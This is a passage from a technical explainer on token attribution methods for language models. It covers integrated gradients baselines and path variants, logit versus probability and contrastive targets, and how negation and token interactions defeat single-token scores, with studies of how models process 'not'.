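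Enguehard compared padding and mask baselines for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three film-review datasets, SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Switching from padding to the mask raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients, measured by deleting the top 20% of tokens, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT, it rose from 0.251 to 0.445 on SST2 and from 0.186 to 0.534 on IMDB.

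Enguehard also reports log-odds, the change in log probability when a filler replaces the top tokens (more negative is better). These figures are harder to compare across baselines, probably because the test used a different filler for each set of results. Gradient times input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT on SST2 change from −0.454 in the padding results to −0.263 in the mask results, while its comprehensiveness stays at 0.092.

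### Models that never saw a mask

Most chatbot models learn only to predict the next token, and their training contains no masks. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how abnormal masked text is for one such model, Google's small Gemma-2b. In SST2 sentences, the study replaced the 10 to 50% of tokens that an attribution method had ranked highest. It counted a result as abnormal if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences.

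For the version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions, 93 to 98.5% of the masked sentences were abnormal, compared with at most 0.5% for a version trained further as a sentiment classifier. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the difference to the classifier training, which they say makes a model less sensitive to the general properties of text, including the ones that make a masked sentence odd. The low rate doesn't mean the classifier had learned to treat a mask as missing information.

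Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that developers should solve the baseline problem during training. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model learns to restore text in which masks have replaced a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. The mask therefore becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for integrated gradients. They say autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, have no such baseline because they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information.

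The argument is sound for the two ends of the path but weaker for the middle. A fully masked text is an ordinary training example for Steerling, whereas BERT's training masks only part of each text. But in Steerling's training each position holds either a mask or a word, never 60% of one and 40% of the other, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states that the model was trained on. They also define a token's effect as the fall in the logit when a mask replaces that token alone. This is occlusion, which can give a different answer from integrated gradients, as it does for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The four interpretability metrics that they track as their models grow all concern the human-readable concepts inside the model, so they don't measure how well the input scores predict the effect of masking a token.

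The claim about autoregressive models is also about training, not architecture. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that added masks during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. A user of an ordinary chatbot model can also avoid the problem by comparing a word with an alternative instead of with its absence. Replacing Palm Coast with Seattle, for example, leaves a normal sentence at both ends of the comparison. Miglani and colleagues extend this to a set of replacements, such as a sample of common first names in place of "Dave", so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary alternative. However, someone must choose the alternatives for each word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, also lists average embeddings and random text as possible baselines and tells students to always justify their choice.

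### Why the straight path leaves the language

A vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space. The straight line from the mask to "good" starts and ends at two of these points and will almost never pass through a third. Halfway along the path, every position holds a vector that matches no token, because all the tokens move together. The gradients there are the network's true gradients, but they describe its behaviour on inputs that correspond to no text.

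Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed bending the path so that it passes close to real words. For each word, their procedure works backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. Collect the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding space.
2. Pick one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" rule picks the neighbour that step 3 would move least, and the "max-count" rule picks the one with the most numbers already between the word and the baseline.
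3. Adjust the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the word's and the baseline's, and use the result as the next point on the path.
4. Continue from the anchor until the path has $m$ points, then go to the baseline.

In a two-dimensional example with $m = 10$, the word is at (4, 2), the baseline at (0, 0) and the anchor at (3, 2.5). The anchor's first number lies between the baseline's and the word's, so it stays. The second is too large, so the procedure replaces it with 1.8, the word's value moved a tenth of the way to the baseline. The path goes through (3, 1.8), near the anchor but not on it.

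The scores then add up each slope times the length of the step taken there:

$$\text{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

Integrating gradients along the discretized path is still a path method, so it keeps completeness, sensitivity, linearity and implementation invariance, at least for the exact integral. Because the path is no longer a straight line, the results that single out integrated gradients don't apply. Rotating the embedding space leaves a token's ordinary integrated gradients score unchanged, but it can change the discretized path and the resulting scores, because that path depends on whether each embedding coordinate lies in range.

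Checking the total is also harder, because adding steps changes the path and makes it longer. Sanyal and Ren found that the completeness error grew as steps were added, so they inserted midpoints between existing points instead. For DistilBERT on SST2, three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the more accurate integral did not give a better ranking, as the log-odds worsened slightly from −1.259 to −1.181.

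Sanyal and Ren tested the method on the three models and three datasets that Enguehard later used, with padding as the baseline. They reported that it outperformed integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST2, the log-odds fell from −0.950 to −1.259, and the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. People who ranked highlighted sentences by how well the highlights justified the prediction also preferred the new method, which is evidence of plausibility.

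Whether staying near real words caused the improvement is much less certain. The correlation between distance from real words and log-odds averaged only 0.32, and for RoBERTa on IMDB it was −0.68. Sanyal and Ren also picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. For DistilBERT on IMDB, integrated gradients had log-odds of −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the best version of the full method −0.878. The search for neighbours therefore accounts for about a tenth of the full method's gain over integrated gradients.

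Enguehard's results are more damaging to the discretized version. With the mask as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. Enguehard also objected that the numbers along a path don't have to move in only one direction, because the integral exists and completeness holds either way. This is correct, but the restriction is still useful because it excludes paths that double back, whose scores can have the wrong sign.

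### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard instead attributed the problem to moving all the words together. Halfway along the path, every word is a blend of the mask and its own embedding, and the meaning of the sentence may have nothing to do with the original. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves only the word it is scoring from the mask to its embedding and keeps every other word at its real value, repeating this for each word.

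Completeness now holds for each word separately. If $x^{(i)}$ is the text with only token $i$ masked, the products for that token add up to

$$\text{SIG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)})$$

Enguehard states this equation but doesn't note that its right-hand side is the occlusion score, the drop in output from masking a token. With enough steps, the method therefore gives each token its occlusion score. The final rescaling divides all the scores by one number, so it doesn't change their ranking. One extra run of the model per token would produce the same ranking without gradients. Enguehard compared the method with five gradient-based methods but not with occlusion.

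The method also has occlusion's main weakness, which is that a sentence's scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output from a fully masked text. For BERT on SST2, the average gap between the sum and that change was 4.82, compared with 0.30 for integrated gradients.

Sequential integrated gradients still satisfies implementation invariance. Enguehard says that it does not satisfy symmetry, and gives as a counterexample a function of two words whose order makes no difference. But if both words are $w$, their scores are $f(w, w) - f(\text{mask}, w)$ and $f(w, w) - f(w, \text{mask})$, which are equal for any such function. Symmetry can fail only between single numbers in the embeddings of two different words.

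In the tests with a mask baseline, sequential integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than the ordinary method in seven of the nine combinations. For BERT on SST2, the scores were 0.392 and 0.345. Tests that remove tokens naturally favour a method that ranks tokens by the effect of removing them. Computing time grows with the length of the text, because each word needs its own path. An SST2 sentence has about 25 words, so the method takes about 25 times as long as integrated gradients with the same number of steps. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT on a single graphics processor. Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 worsened the log-odds only slightly, from −1.19 to −1.14. GPT-2, a next-token predictor, has no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding instead.

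### Even spacing along the line

In 2024, Sinha Roy and Kundu returned to the idea of a path that passes near real words. They objected that the 2021 path can stray far from both the word and the baseline, and that its points can bunch together. Their method, uniform discretized integrated gradients, first places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for a real word near each one. It then picks an anchor by the greedy or max-count rule and adjusts the anchor's coordinates as before. The path stays close to the line, and the baseline is the mask token.

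In theory the method keeps the same axioms as its predecessor, but its scores miss the required total by a median of 15 to 31%, depending on the model and dataset. This is far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues considered acceptable. Sinha Roy and Kundu present it as progress because they measured errors of 30 to 110% for the 2021 method. For DistilBERT on SST2, they measured an error of 33% with that method, whereas Sanyal and Ren reported under 5%.

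Their tests covered BERT and DistilBERT on the three sets of reviews, plus a BERT model that answers questions by marking the first and last word of the answer in a passage. The new method had the best comprehensiveness in nearly every test, but its lead on question answering was small. For the first word of the answer, it scored 0.742, against 0.732 for integrated gradients and 0.724 for the 2021 method. The SST2 figures for integrated gradients exactly match Sanyal and Ren's, which came from a padding baseline. The comparison is therefore flawed, because the new method differs from integrated gradients in baseline as well as path. Enguehard had already published results for a straight path with a mask baseline, and they are better in all six combinations of model and review dataset, although the samples of reviews were not always the same.

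The comprehensiveness figures below are for DistilBERT on SST2. Those for the uniform method come from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the others come from Enguehard.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline | Time for the same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 1 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | about 2 times |
| Uniform discretized | not tested | 0.389 | about 6 times |
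| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | once per word |

Changing the filler token, which requires no extra computation, improved integrated gradients more than either way of bending the path. The uniform method also did slightly better for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes with 10 steps than with 30, which is another sign that a more accurate integral doesn't raise scores on these tests. All the models in the table's studies are small and process text in both directions, and nearly all the texts are film reviews, so the ranking may not hold for chatbot models.

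### Logit, probability or difference

The target matters even for a classifier with two classes. If $p$ is the probability of one class and $z$ its logit, then

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. With the probability as the target, integrated gradients therefore gives slopes about 25 times as much weight where the path passes through $p = 0.5$ as where it passes through $p = 0.99$. The plain gradient is taken at only one point, so the factor is the same for every token and the ranking doesn't change. This matches the results in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, where the choice between logits and probabilities mattered for integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods. With a mask baseline and one planted token in IMDB reviews, the share of tokens that integrated gradients ranked correctly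 for BERT was 0.99 with the logit and 0.80 with the probability. On a dataset of toxic comments, the shares were 0.69 and 0.27.

For generated text, the choice is wider because each next token competes with tens of thousands of others. A logit by itself can mislead, since an input token that raises every logit by the same amount gets a high score but has no effect on what the model writes. The log probability takes the competition into account. Its gradient for target token $t$ is

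$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

so it compares the target with a weighted average of all the candidates, in which likely ones count for more.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed comparing the target with one chosen alternative, called the foil. The quantity to explain is then $z_t - z_f$, which equals $\log p_t - \log p_f$ because the softmax normalizer cancels. In their example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to give the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

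A toy model with invented numbers shows how the ranking changes. Suppose that "barking", "crying" and "walking" are the only candidates, that all their logits are zero at the baseline, and that each input token adds a fixed amount to each logit:

| Input token | Adds to "barking" | Adds to "crying" | Adds to "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

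The probability of "barking" rises from 0.33 at the baseline to 0.62. Integrated gradients gives these scores for four possible targets:

| Input token | Logit of "barking" | Probability of "barking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.1 | **0.8** |
| dog | 1.5 | **0.15** | **1.4** | 0.1 |
| from | **3.0** | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

For the same model and prompt, the token "from" ranks first when the target is the logit and last when it is the probability. In that prompt, "dog" explains why the model scores "barking" higher than "crying", and "stop" explains why it scores "barking" higher than "walking".

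By linearity, the contrastive scores are the target's scores minus the foil's. Some implementations break this relation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, for example, divide each set of scores by its own norm before subtracting, so the results no longer add up to the change in the logit difference. In the toy model, the scores for "barking" against "crying" then become −0.01 for "stop", 0.40 for "dog" and −0.10 for "from", although "stop" and "from" both slightly favour "barking".

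Yin and Neubig tested contrastive versions of the gradient's length, gradient times input and occlusion, but not of integrated gradients. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and wrote rules to pick out the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "Katherine". For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model, the contrastive scores generally pointed to that word more often than the ordinary scores did. The ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The rules reflect what a linguist would expect a model to use, so agreement with them doesn't prove that GPT-2 used the same evidence.

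They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, so the contrast helped only slightly. When GPT-2's choice differed from the word in the original text, the figures were 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.3%, all close to chance.

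The foil must also be chosen. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the label with the second-highest logit, so the attribution explains why the model preferred its first choice to the runner-up. If the reply has several words, they can be explained separately or together. Miglani and colleagues used Shapley values on the prompt about Dave, the lawyer from Palm Coast, to which the model replied that his interests were golf, hiking and cooking. "Palm Coast" had the highest score for golf, 1.08, but scored −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so explaining the three hobbies together would make the city look irrelevant and put "lawyer" first, with 0.59.

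## Negation and the limits of one score per token

In the toy model for "barking", each input token added a fixed amount to each logit, so one score per token described the model completely. "Not" doesn't add a fixed amount, because it makes "good" worse and "bad" better, and carries no sentiment before "Tuesday". A single score for "not" therefore has to summarise an effect that depends on another word.

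### Two models with the same scores

Let $n$ be 1 if a text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the same for "good". A sentiment model that handles negation correctly could compute

$$f = g - 2ng$$

The product $ng$ is an interaction because it is 0 unless both words are present. We call the model with this term the composing model. A cruder shortcut model computes $f = -n$, so "not" always lowers the score and "good" has no effect.

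| Text | Composing model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
| not good | −1 | −1 |

If we explain "not good" with the empty text as the baseline, $n$ and $g$ both equal $\alpha$ on the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the composing model, the slope for $n$ is $-2\alpha$, which averages −1. The slope for $g$ is $1 - 2\alpha$, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives "not" a score of −1 and "good" a score of 0. In the shortcut model, the slopes are −1 and 0 throughout, so the scores are the same.

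The two heatmaps would be identical, with "not" in the colour for negative words and "good" in white, even though the models give different outputs for "good" alone and for "not" alone. The white is also misleading for the composing model, because deleting "good" would move the output from −1 to 0. "Good" scores 0 only because it raises the output on the first half of the path and lowers it equally on the second.

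A pair of models like this exists for any model and any text. Given the scores that integrated gradients assigns to the tokens, we can define a second model that adds up those scores for the tokens present, and integrated gradients gives this second model exactly the same scores. So every heatmap is compatible with a model in which no word affects any other, and a single heatmap can't show whether a model combined "not" with "good" or used a shortcut.

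Shapley values have the same problem. The words can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it contributes 0 and "good" then contributes −1. If "good" comes first, it contributes 1 and "not" then contributes −2. The averages are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". These match the earlier scores because the two methods always agree on functions built from sums and products of different 0/1 variables.

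Occlusion separates the two models. In the composing model, removing "not" changes the output from −1 to 1, so "not" scores −2, and removing "good" changes it from −1 to 0, so "good" scores −1. In the shortcut model, the scores are −1 and 0. But the additive model $f = -2n - g$ also gets −2 and −1, and it can be distinguished from the composing model only by comparing the sum of the scores with the output. The additive model's output for "not good" is −3, which equals the sum, while the composing model's output is −1. In the composing model, the difference of −2 between the sum of the scores and the change in output is the size of the interaction.

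Users of integrated gradients can also learn more by comparing texts. If we add a variable $b$ for "bad", the composing model becomes $f = (g - b)(1 - 2n)$. In "not bad", "not" now gets +1 and "bad" gets 0, whereas the shortcut model gives "not" a score of −1 in every text. A score for "not" that changes sign with the neighbouring word is evidence of composition, but seeing the change requires at least two heatmaps.

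Treating the variables as 0 or 1 is an idealisation. In a real model "not" enters as an embedding, and the scores depend partly on how the model behaves on the blends along the path. For example, $f = g - 2n^2g$ has the same output as the composing model for all four texts in the table, because 1 squared is 1. But its scores in "not good" are −4/3 for "not" and 1/3 for "good". With higher powers of $n$ the scores approach −2 and 1, the same as those of the additive model $f = g - 2n$. That model is a more plausible shortcut, in which "good" is a good word and "not" a bad one. So the exact zero for "good" in the toy example is unlikely to appear in BERT, but the ambiguity between composition and addition remains.

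*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) demonstrated a similar failure on a small neural network that had learned exclusive-or, a function of two features that is high when exactly one is on and low otherwise. With both features off as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same scores to the input with both on as to the input with both off. The formula $f = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ shows why. With both features off, the input is the same as the baseline, so both scores are 0. With both on, the slope for each feature is $1 - 2\alpha$, which averages 0 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so both scores are again 0.

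The phrase "not unhappy" behaves roughly like exclusive-or. Suppose the baseline is "happy" and the target output is how unhappy the text sounds. Adding either "not" or "un" alone raises the output, but adding both roughly cancels the effect, so both could score near zero, as if neither were there.

### Trained models that add instead of composing

Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, found much the same behaviour in trained networks as in the shortcut model. They trained small sentiment models from scratch on film-review sentences and the labelled phrases inside them. One model consisted of a single self-attention layer, the component that lets transformers combine information from different tokens. Its output is a weighted sum of one score per token, and their analysis predicts that training will push each token's score towards the label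 it most often appears with. "Not" appeared 2,086 times in negative examples and 813 times in positive ones, so it got a negative score.

To test the model, they put "not" in front of adjectives. This lowered the output for positive adjectives, as it should, but it also lowered the output further for negative ones, so a phrase like "not bad" scored lower than "bad". Testing only phrases like "not good" would have suggested that the model understood negation. Sun and colleagues saw similar patterns in a convolutional network, which processes text in short windows of neighbouring words, and in a transformer.

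A model that multiplies the vectors of neighbouring words did better, and in it "not" made negative adjectives less negative. This fits the toy example, where the composing model differs from an additive one by a product term. The networks used vectors of only 64 numbers, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to extend to transformers with many layers. Their result still shows that training on ordinary reviews can produce the shortcut.

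### Scores for pairs of tokens

One remedy is to score pairs of tokens. Janizek and colleagues noticed that the integrated gradients score of token $i$ is itself a function of the whole input, so they applied integrated gradients to that score. They call this method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives.

The derivation is short. At an input $z$, the score of feature $i$ is $z_i - x'_i$ times the integral, over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, of the slope along the path from the baseline to $z$. To find how feature $j$ affects this score, take its slope with respect to $z_j$. The second derivative of $f$ appears inside the integral, together with a factor $\alpha$, because a small change in $z_j$ moves the point on the path by only $\alpha$ times as much. The second round of integrated gradients then averages this slope along the line $z = x' + \beta(x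 - x')$. On that line $z_i - x'_i$ is $\beta(x_i - x'_i)$, which brings in a factor $\beta$. For two different features the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

When $i = j$, $\Gamma_{ij}$ has an additional term because $z_i$ also appears in the factor in front of the integral. The interaction terms also satisfy completeness. Summing $\Gamma_{ij}$ over all $j$ gives the ordinary score of $i$, and summing over both $i$ and $j$ gives the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

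In the composing model, the second derivative with respect to $n$ and $g$ is −2 everywhere, and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼. The pair term for "not" and "good" is therefore −½. It counts twice, once as the effect of "good" on the score of "not" and once as the reverse. Subtracting it from each word's ordinary score leaves that word's main effect, which is −1 + ½ = −½ for "not" and 0 + ½ = ½ for "good". In the shortcut model, the second derivative is 0, so the pair term is 0 and the main effect of "not" is its full score of −1. The pair term distinguishes the two models, which ordinary integrated gradients could not do.

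The main effects are harder to accept, since "not" alone does nothing in the composing model but has a main effect of −½. This happens because Integrated Hessians leaves half of every product of two variables in the main effects.

The Harsanyi dividend, from game theory, makes a cleaner division. It is the part of the output that appears only when all the words in a set $T$ are present, after subtracting everything that smaller sets explain:

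$$a(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|} f(S)$$

For "not" and "good", the dividend is the output for both words, minus the outputs for each alone, plus the output for the empty text: −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2. The dividend of each single word equals its output alone, which is 0 for "not" and 1 for "good". For any selection of words, the model's output is the sum of the dividends of every set of words in that selection. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that no other measure of such joint effects has this property.

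Dividends also explain why "good" scores 0. A Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the words in its set, so the −2 becomes −1 for "not" and −1 for "good". For "good", this half of the negation cancels the dividend of 1 that the word has by itself.

A text of $k$ tokens has $2^k - 1$ dividends, which is 127 for seven tokens and over 33 million for 25, far too many to read. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that well-trained networks usually have only a small number of dividends that matter, and that each works like an AND, affecting the output only when all of its words are present. If so, a short list of dividends could describe the output well, but someone would still have to work out which ones belong on it.

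Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, limit the length of the explanation in advance. The user chooses a maximum set size, say two. Each single word gets its effect when added to an empty text. Each pair $i, j$ gets the average of

$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)$$

over random orders of adding the words, where $S$ holds the words that come before both. They proved that only this rule satisfies versions of the usual Shapley axioms plus one more, which prevents the effect of a larger set from leaking into the scores of sets below the maximum size. With a maximum size of one it reduces to the Shapley value. For "not good", where no third word exists, the index equals the dividends.

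| Scores for "not good" | "not" | "good" | Pair, in total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing model, integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | none | −1 |
| Composing model, Integrated Hessians | −½ | ½ | −1 | −1 |
| Composing model, Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Shortcut model, all three methods | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Scores for pairs of tokens have the same problem with longer phrases that single-token scores have with pairs. Suppose a model gives 1 for "good", 2 for "very good", and −1 for both "not good" and "not very good", while "not", "very" and "not very" give 0. The dividends are 1 for "good", 1 for "very" with "good", −2 for "not" with "good", and −1 for all three words together. A Shapley-Taylor index limited to pairs splits that last −1 equally among the three pairs. "Not very" then scores −⅓, although those words have no effect without "good". Other methods avoid this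 limit by scoring a chosen group of words as a unit, as *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) does with "very bad" in "not very bad".

Reducing the computation needed to find interactions can cause some to be missed. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a convolutional network trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. But to keep the computation manageable, they first used integrated gradients to select a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those. In the composing model, "good" scores 0 in "not good", so a filter of this kind would discard it, and its interaction with "not" would never be tested.

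Integrated Hessians avoids running the model on every subset, but it relies on second derivatives. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist, and all pair terms would be 0 too. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. DistilBERT already uses a smooth activation function and needs no replacement.

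The double integral is equivalent to a single integral in which the point a fraction $u$ of the way from baseline to input has weight $-u\ln u$. This weight is largest at about $u = 0.37$ and falls to zero at the real input. Pair scores therefore depend most heavily on blends of about one third word and two thirds baseline. These blends don't correspond to real words, so the doubts about using such inputs fully apply.

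Janizek and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, where the true interactions were known, and got mixed results. They compared the true interactions in each example with the ones the method found. The rank correlation was 0.991 for products (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.313 for minimums and maximums, which was still better than the 0.271 of an older game-theoretic index. Negation in a trained model could resemble either kind of interaction.

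### "This movie was not bad"

Janizek and colleagues also used their method to compare how two sentiment models handled the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, pretrained on a large amount of text and fine-tuned on film reviews, predicted positive with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network trained from scratch on the same reviews predicted negative with 97.6% confidence. The pair scores fit these predictions. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" is a negative word. In the convolutional network, most of the prominent interactions were negative, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

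The example shows what pair scores add. A heatmap of single words would have to colour "not" or "bad" as praise, or show no source for the positive prediction. The two models classified 91% and 82% of held-out reviews correctly. Janizek and colleagues offer negation as one reason for the gap, though one sentence can't show how much of the gap negation explains.

A positive pair score is also weaker evidence of negation than it looks. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative adjectives interact positively with one another in DistilBERT, although they don't negate each other. The model was already 99.8% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, so more negative adjectives could barely lower the output. Each adjective would lower the output a lot on its own, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, and the difference appears as a positive interaction.

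The same could happen with "not bad" in a model that treats both words as negative. If each word alone gives −1 and both together give −1.2, their dividend is −1.2 + 1 + 1 = 0.8, so the pair score is positive even though the model hasn't learned that "not" reverses "bad". DistilBERT's prediction of 98.2% positive rules this out, because two negative words with diminishing effect can't produce it. Pair scores therefore need to be read alongside the outputs for the separate words. Janizek and colleagues also found many unintuitive interactions, and suggest that the training data may have been too small or that the model had learned effects involving more than two words.

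### What happens to "not" inside the model

Attribution methods compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In 2026, two groups of researchers studied how larger models process negation internally, and attribution scores can be compared with their findings.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. A typical pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". For each pair they fixed two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and counted a model as correct if the right one had the higher logit. They also measured "sensitivity" (unrelated to the axiom of that name), the share of pairs in which negating the prompt shifted the difference between the two logits in the right direction.

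| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts (%) | Accuracy, negated prompts (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Negated prompts, late attention switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

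According to the sensitivity figures, "not" almost always moved the logits in the right direction, but often not far enough to change which of the two candidates scored higher. An accuracy near 50% therefore does not mean guessing here. This is also why a model can write that an animal that cannot fly is a bird. Across OLMo-2 training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on and later recovered, which suggests a learned bias towards the positive answer.

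Zhou and colleagues traced the bias to attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. Attention heads carry information between token positions. These heads promote words that go with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian", whether or not the prompt negates it. To test this, the researchers let the heads from a certain layer onwards attend only to the first token and the current one. Models already put 64 to 80% of their attention on these two positions in such prompts, so the restriction is fairly mild. It raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they use the best layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so these heads are only part of the explanation.

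The correct processing takes place earlier. Zhou and colleagues describe it in these steps, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B:

1. In the early layers, attention heads carry information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple linear classifier could tell from that position almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation.
2. Around layer 14, attention heads pass a representation of the whole phrase, such as "not gas", to the last position, where the prediction takes shape.
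3. In later layers, components that work on one position at a time turn this representation into support for particular answers.

Zhou and colleagues interpreted the vectors in step 2 with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an internal vector to show which tokens it makes most likely. For "not gas" these included "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". In more than 80% of the prompts, at least one of the top ten tokens at some layer between 10 and 18 was related to the negated phrase. This standard is lenient, and another language model judged whether the tokens were related. In more than 30% of prompts, the most strongly suppressed tokens included some related to the original word, such as "Europeans" for "not Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly construct the meaning of "not gas" and, to a lesser extent, suppress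 "gas". Interventions also provided evidence that these layers matter. Switching off attention around layer 14 made accuracy fall sharply, and switching it off around layer 17, where shortcut heads operate, made it rise.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and their negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) notes, however, that newer models do better on recent negation benchmarks. In the Yoon and Lim study, models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it originally.

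When the open models did answer correctly, Yoon and colleagues found that negation weakened the heads that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened support for a favoured alternative in the same category, such as "Paris". They give suppression a larger role than Zhou and colleagues do. The difference may come from the questions. "Not gas" naturally means solid or liquid, whereas "not the capital of Spain" describes nothing in particular, so a model has little to construct.

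### What a token score would have shown

Integrated gradients could have detected some of this. Suppose the baseline is the prompt with "indeed", the input is the prompt with "not", and the target is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". If the prompts differ in only one token, completeness gives that token the entire change in the target. Zhou and colleagues count a pair as sensitive when this change is positive, so "not" would have scored positive in 95 to 98% of pairs. A user who saw that score next to a wrong answer could correctly conclude that the negation had affected the model's output but something else had outweighed it.

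If the target had been the logit of "frog" alone and the baseline had used mask or padding tokens, a reader could easily have mistaken a low score on "not" for a sign that the model did not use the word.

A token score could not have shown what outweighed the negation. "Amphibian" affects the answer by at least two routes. It supports "frog" through the shortcut heads and "dog" through the representation of "not amphibian". Its score shows only the net effect of these routes, and the same is true of "not". In the model that Yoon and colleagues studied most closely, the direct route from the negation to the last position had an effect of only about 1%. Most of the influence first went through words like "the capital of", and a heatmap of the input does not show this intermediate step.

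A pair score for "not" and "amphibian" would also show that the two words act together, but not whether the model constructs "not amphibian" or suppresses "frog". Integrated gradients and Integrated Hessians are both implementation invariant, so they give the same scores to two networks whose outputs always agree, even if one constructs and the other suppresses. Zhou and colleagues could address the question only because they read and altered the model's internal vectors.

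### Negation inside a word

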